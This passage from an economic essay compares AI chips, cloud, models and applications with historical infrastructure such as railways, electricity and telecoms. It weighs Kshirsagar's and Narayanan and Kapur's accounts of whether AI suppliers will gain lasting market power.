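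This is multi-homing on a large scale, but it also shows that switching is not always easy. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing Chinese models across the economy would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees compare this to the $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in American telephone networks. The comparison probably overstates the cost for most firms, since replacing software does not require physical work on telephone masts. It is fairer about how hard the models are to find, since other companies can rename them and build them into their own products.

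A downloaded model gives its user more security than a rented one, because the developer cannot switch it off or raise its price. The user still depends on someone to release the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee says that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. When Elastic and Redis tightened their licences, Amazon and others could keep improving the last free version of the code. An AI model is harder to continue, because matching the latest rivals may require a new training run and a large research team.

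Observers often say that Chinese open-weight models are about six months behind the best American ones. The committees write that this no longer holds in some areas, particularly cybersecurity. They report that by September 2026 a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. This example implies a delay of about five months, so it does not show that the gap has closed, though the committees have good reason to worry about anyone having so capable a model.

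Some of this progress may depend on the leaders. The committees say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and trained their own models on those answers. They also say that leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and rely on state funds and subsidised computing. If so, these firms show that rivals can follow quickly, but they are weaker evidence that a follower can support itself. The committees are arguing for an American alternative and for tougher action against China, so they have an interest in stressing these points.

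Chinese developers also need scarce chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors, which Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US export rules. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, but Korinek and Vipra judged in 2024 that the industry still had trouble matching the leaders' technology. Whoever controls the supply of chips can thus affect competition among models, even when the models are free.

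### Applications

Starting an AI application takes little money. OpenAI began letting customers build custom versions of ChatGPT in late 2023, and more than 100,000 appeared within about a year. Many were probably little used, but a small firm with specialised knowledge can now sell a legal or medical assistant without training a general model.

Reaching users is harder. By early 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and Google and Microsoft could add assistants to Gmail and Office, which hundreds of millions of people already had. The OECD lists default placement, exclusive distribution and bundling among the main risks in this layer. Google's position in search shows that defaults can matter even when switching takes seconds.

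Most chatbots do little to stop a user from trying another, but monthly fees discourage people from keeping two. Someone who splits work between two $20-a-month assistants pays $40, while a business that pays per request spends no more by using several similarly priced suppliers. Korinek and Vipra suggest services that offer several models for one fee, and common interfaces that let programs switch between models.

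Switching may become harder as assistants do more. Küsters and Kullas expect competition to centre on personalised agents. An agent that has learned a user's contacts, habits and unfinished tasks is harder to replace than a chatbot that answers isolated questions. A company that gives an agent access to its internal systems also has to check the agent's security, and repeat the check for a new supplier. The OECD thinks this could favour large firms that sell security products together with AI.

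### The closest historical mechanism for each layer

| Layer | Closest historical mechanism | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Economies of scale, as in electricity generation, with a software interface that one firm owns, as with Windows | The largest customers can design their own chips, while few PC makers could have written a substitute for Windows |
| Cloud | Scale and load diversity, as in Insull's Chicago, with switching costs for established customers | Distant data centres can compete for the same work, and several very large firms do so |
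| Models | Copying of the IBM PC's start-up code | The leaders replace their models every few months, while the start-up code changed little |
| Applications | Default placement, as in web search | The most popular chatbot belongs to a firm that does not control the main phones, browsers or office programs |

The third premise requires only one bottleneck, and chips are the clearest example. Every AI service needs chips, whether its model is open or closed, and a single manufacturer makes most of the best ones.

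The model layer is the hardest to classify. Compaq and its rivals kept up with IBM because a computer that ran last year's programs was good enough for most buyers. AI companies behind the leaders can likewise compete for any task that last year's best model can do, and falling prices suggest that such tasks make up a large share of demand. These companies offer little competition for work that only the newest models can do. If customers increasingly need that work, and AI research lets the leaders widen their advantage, the market for models will resemble the market for Windows more than the market for PC clones.

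## Whether owners of consolidated infrastructure gained lasting power

Premise 4 of the argument from precedent is that whoever controls a layer others cannot avoid gains power over them. The owner can have a large market share, keep much of what users gain from the layer, and refuse users or steer what they do, but owners often have some of these advantages without the others. PhonePe and Google Pay handle 77% of India's UPI payments, but they earn no fees from them and cannot turn away a rival's customers. America's railways in the late nineteenth century could favour one town over another, yet many of their owners struggled to pay their debts.

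### Kshirsagar's three limits

The lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that the owners of railways, electricity and telecoms consolidated their industries but could not capture most of the benefits. American railways merged after a financial panic in 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track. An Iowa farmer who could now sell grain in Chicago had reason to buy machinery and fertiliser and to specialise in the most profitable crops, but the railway received only the freight charge.

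Electricity followed a similar course. Insull's investors lost more than $2 billion when his group collapsed, but factories kept using cheap power. In a factory with one steam engine, the machines had to stand along the belts that carried its power. Electric motors let factory owners put each machine where the work required it, which eventually made assembly lines possible.

Suppose a warehouse and a machine works each buy 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year at 3 cents, so each pays $3,000. The warehouse uses the power for lighting and saves $1,000 compared with gas. The machine works rearranges its production and earns an extra $50,000. To take more of that $50,000, the utility would have to know about it and be free to charge the machine works more, or else go into manufacturing itself. Kshirsagar argues that past owners faced an obstacle to each of these steps and that AI suppliers do not.

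| Limit on the owner | Railways, electricity and telecoms | AI suppliers, according to Kshirsagar |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated or uniform charges | Customers paid by weight and distance, by the kilowatt-hour, or by subscription | Customers pay for each token (a short piece of text), and no regulator caps the price |
| Little knowledge of customers' work | Owners saw how much customers used, but not which crops, processes or websites made the most money | Suppliers can see which applications are growing and what kinds of requests they send |
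| Difficulty entering customers' businesses | Farms and factories needed different skills, and regulators blocked some railways that tried to expand | Microsoft and Google already sell office software that competes with their customers' products |

He also thinks AI suppliers provide more of the finished product than ordinary cloud companies do. Netflix ran its own programs on the servers it rented from Amazon, whereas a company that builds a legal assistant on a rented model relies on the supplier for much of the reasoning as well as the computing.

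The contrast in pricing is weaker than it looks. A price per token is as uniform as a price per kilowatt-hour, and it does not rise when a customer uses the tokens more profitably. Railways generally charged more per ton for valuable goods than for coal or grain. The lack of a price cap matters only if rivals fail to hold prices down, and quality-adjusted model prices fell by nearly 80%, according to the OECD.

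Suppliers also can't always see what their customers do. Airbnb runs downloaded models on servers in the United States, so the models' developers learn nothing from its requests. The third difference is the most convincing, because Microsoft can sell a model to a software company and also sell an assistant to that company's customers, while no railway competed with most of the farmers it served.

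### How long AI chips stay useful

Past booms left behind equipment that newcomers could use. Forty-seven local telephone carriers went bankrupt in the United States between 2000 and 2003, and other firms bought fibre-optic cable at very low prices and used it for decades. Railway track from the 1880s was still economically useful in the 1920s. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar expects a collapse in AI investment to leave behind much less usable equipment. He estimates that AI chips stay useful for one to three years, because heavy use wears them out and better ones soon replace them.

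Companies usually spread the cost of these chips over five or six years in their accounts. Kshirsagar thinks this helps the largest suppliers offer low prices while customers are still choosing between them. In his example, Microsoft spends $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware. If the hardware lasts three years, replacing each year's purchases costs about $13 billion a year, but accounts that spread the cost over six years show only about $7 billion.

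If Microsoft repeated the same purchases every year, the gap between the two methods would grow from about $7 billion in the first year to $20 billion in the third, then disappear by the sixth. By then, customers might have signed long contracts and built their systems around one supplier. But Microsoft pays the same cash for the chips under either method, so the accounting acts as a subsidy only if better-looking reported profits help the company raise capital more cheaply or lead managers to set lower prices.

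The evidence for such short lives is thin. The software engineer Sean Goedecke traced the common claim of "three years at most" to one anonymous person quoted online by another. Nvidia says that older chips find new buyers for less demanding work. Kshirsagar disputed this in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), citing the hourly rent for an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, which had fallen from more than $8 to about $2.10 by December 2025. He expected newer chips, which do more work with the same electricity, to make the H100 uneconomic to run.

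Rents on one-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. According to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report, H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to November, though tight credit may explain part of the increase. Ornn, a firm that sells data on computing prices, suggests in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that demand for open-weight models also contributed by keeping older chips useful.

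A chip that went on sale in 2022 earned more in its fourth year than in its third, which is hard to reconcile with a lifespan of one to three years. But the rise may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in late November.

Newcomers need infrastructure that is cheap as well as long-lasting. Fibre became cheap because companies had laid far more than they could sell. If AI companies have overbuilt in the same way, their chips could give newcomers a few years of cheap computing, though not decades. Some of the other infrastructure would last longer. Power, cooling and construction account for about 40% of AI infrastructure spending in a McKinsey projection that Kshirsagar cites.

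### Partnerships that did not stay exclusive

Kshirsagar's account of AI depends heavily on coalitions between cloud companies and model developers. He describes OpenAI as structurally dependent on Microsoft, its exclusive cloud provider, and Anthropic as tied to Amazon. In his view, the cloud company can collect much of the profit and still choose to compete with its partner.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI has loosened in two steps. In late 2025, Microsoft gave up its right to be the first choice for OpenAI's new cloud work, and OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud.

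| Subject | Terms from April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Where OpenAI sells its products | Any cloud, but Azure normally gets them first |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | No more revenue share |
| Ownership | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |

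Microsoft and OpenAI both gained from ending their exclusive agreement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products. An OpenAI executive had complained in an April memo that the old terms limited the company's reach among business customers, according to index.vn's *openai and microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*.

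Some of the exclusivity moved to Amazon, which agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI added $100 billion to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS, and Amazon became the only outside cloud company that may distribute one of OpenAI's new products for businesses. OpenAI now has more bargaining power with each cloud company but still depends on the same small group.

Anthropic's position is similar. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts that Anthropic must pay three cloud companies whether or not it uses the computing power. Google is due $121.3 billion, more than Amazon ($110.0 billion) or Microsoft ($44.9 billion). Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Kshirsagar was right that developers depend on cloud companies,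 but developers have found it easier to add partners than he expected.

### Why model prices might fall to cost

In July 2026, Narayanan and Kapur, two of Kshirsagar's colleagues at Princeton, published a different account of who will profit from AI. *Up the Stack* studies railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and airlines, and finds that in four of these six industries the firms that built the infrastructure ended up with thin margins. Airlines typically keep only 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit, although businesses everywhere benefit from air travel. The paper reports that fibre capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the telecom boom. Prices then crashed, and telecom companies lost about $2 trillion in market value.

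Cloud computing and advanced chip manufacturing are the exceptions. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave, and TSMC became almost the only maker of the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that infrastructure owners can keep high profits if they lock in customers as business software does or face very few competitors.

They doubt that developers can do either by selling access to models alone. Economists since Joseph Bertrand, a nineteenth-century French mathematician, have shown that two firms with identical products and costs will undercut each other until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit. Narayanan and Kapur think AI comes unusually close to these conditions. Several developers have models of similar quality and spend similar amounts on training. They can all serve customers anywhere, and software that routes requests between models makes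 switching easy. Open-weight models add to the pressure. Ornn estimates that the cheapest suitable one completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model.

Selling more would not make up for thin margins, according to their arithmetic. They assume that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s and need to recover it within five years, which takes $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion of profit a year. At a net margin of 5%, that would require yearly revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

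This calculation probably overstates the revenue that companies need. Accountants normally deduct a yearly share of the cost of chips and buildings before calculating net margin, so profit doesn't have to cover that cost again. Suppose the industry deducts $800 billion a year for infrastructure and spends another $800 billion on everything else. Annual sales of about $1.7 trillion would give it a 5% margin and recover $4 trillion in five years. That is about 25 times Anthropic's annual rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, a demanding target for the whole industry but far below $16 trillion.

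Prices are also still well above the cost of serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion processing its customers' tokens, so its revenue was nearly seven times that cost. But most of its computing bill went to research (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Its operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, excluding some costs (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

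Narayanan and Kapur would not see these figures as evidence against their prediction, because they expect prices to approach cost only after progress in training slows. Until then, developers keep spending their revenue on better models, and customers pay extra for the newest ones.

### Lock-in above the model

Narayanan and Kapur expect AI developers to escape falling margins by selling products built on their models, which customers will find much harder to replace than the models themselves. A firm can quickly redirect a program's requests to another model, but it is harder to replace an assistant that has stored years of conversations, documents and working procedures.

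The extreme case is a "digital worker", an AI agent that serves every team in a company and accumulates knowledge that nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur point to Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major developer. If the company cannot transfer that knowledge, it is in effect unable to replace the agent. Staff may also lose the ability to do the work unaided.

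Developers could then charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint that an agent resolves. This would give them a direct share of the customer's gains, which the utility in the earlier example could not get. But such a fee would be hard to administer, because a customer could put several complaints into one request and a developer could close complaints without solving them. Developers also don't know their customers' businesses well enough to set fair fees.

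Customer lock-in to AI services is modest so far. OpenAI's store for custom chatbots failed to make customers dependent on it, and many businesses refuse to let AI developers train on their data. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has responded by offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. Microsoft and Google can lock in customers more easily through the office software they already sell.

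This account predicts that power will concentrate around AI products, while Kshirsagar expects it to concentrate around coalitions led by cloud companies. Both predict that customers will have trouble switching suppliers, and both recommend rules to make switching easier.

### Did regulation or competition limit past owners?

The two accounts differ most over why past owners captured so little of the value their infrastructure created. If regulation was the main limit, as Kshirsagar believes, AI suppliers can expect to keep much more, since nobody regulates their prices. If competition would have kept margins thin anyway, AI suppliers should expect thin margins too, unless they find a way to lock customers in.

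Whether owners gained lasting power depended on how many suppliers a customer could choose from. Fibre prices crashed without any regulator ordering a cut, because several companies had laid cable between the same cities. American airlines have had thin margins over the long run even though the government stopped controlling their fares after 1978. Both cases support Narayanan and Kapur. Local electricity supports Kshirsagar, because a household served by one set of wires could not switch to a competitor. Even in electricity, competition had kept prices down somewhat before regulation. Jarrell found that prices rose in the states that began regulating early, where utilities had competed hardest.

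The railways are a useful test because effective regulation came late. Kshirsagar himself writes that the limits began with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 but did not take hold for nearly two decades. Railways with about a quarter of the country's track had already gone bankrupt in the depression that began in 1893, so regulation can hardly have been the main reason for their poor profits. Regulation better explains why railways stayed out of other businesses. Several had bought coal mines along their lines, and in 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves.

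Historians could test the two explanations further by comparing routes that had one railway with routes that had several. If railways earned high profits on routes with only one railway until regulators cut their charges, regulation was what limited profits there. If profits were low even on those routes, the cause must be the economics of running a railway.

For AI, the best evidence would be the gap between the price of tokens and the cost of supplying them. Falling prices alone are not enough, because costs are falling too. If progress slows, several developers still offer equally good models, and prices remain far above cost, then Narayanan and Kapur's prediction about competition will have been wrong. But they gave no date for it, and they can reasonably say it remains untested as long as each new model is clearly better than the last.

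They also set aside the possibility, which they call highly implausible, that one developer uses AI to improve its own AI so quickly that nobody can catch up. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, however, Anthropic makes this kind of self-improvement its core business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic makes this possibility harder to dismiss, although rivals use AI in the same way.

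### A bankrupt railway with power over its customers

Before federal regulation, the Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway charged one customer $39 to send a carload of goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, where several railways competed for freight. It charged another $65 for a similar carload from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Illinois took the company to court under a state law against such charges. The railway went bankrupt in 1884, and two years later the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate journeys that crossed its borders.

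Despite the railway's weak finances, merchants in Gilman still paid $26 more per carload than their competitors in Peoria, a difference that could decide who stayed in business. Low profits may even have widened the gap, since a railway that earns little where it has rivals needs to charge more where it has none. Railways also had political influence. They commonly gave lawmakers and judges free travel, a practice that Congress restricted only in 1906.

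Premise 4 can therefore hold even if the owner is not rich. The Wabash had power because some customers lacked a good alternative, and it used that power to favour one town over another. Thin margins at AI companies would likewise not prove that their customers have good alternatives. But the example does not support the idea that all of a large owner's customers are equally dependent, because shippers in Peoria could bargain when those in Gilman could not.

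AI suppliers already decide who gets scarce capacity. The industry analyst Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. A shortage of computing power is a more likely cause than favouritism, but either would delay a business that relies on one model. Patience adds that the large cloud companies own most of the capacity Anthropic uses, which gives them considerable influence over its costs and therefore its prices. Smaller suppliers may not be able to reduce that influence. Lambda missed a deadline on a $34.9 billion contract, and Nscale has yet to find financing for up to $44.6 billion of capacity.

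Anthropic also deliberately refused customers when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and many people would want a supplier to be able to do so. The refusal kept that ability scarce only briefly, since according to the House committees a Chinese model roughly matched it within five months. Gilman's merchants had no such rival to wait for, and effective federal regulation was still about twenty years away when the Supreme Court ruled against Illinois.
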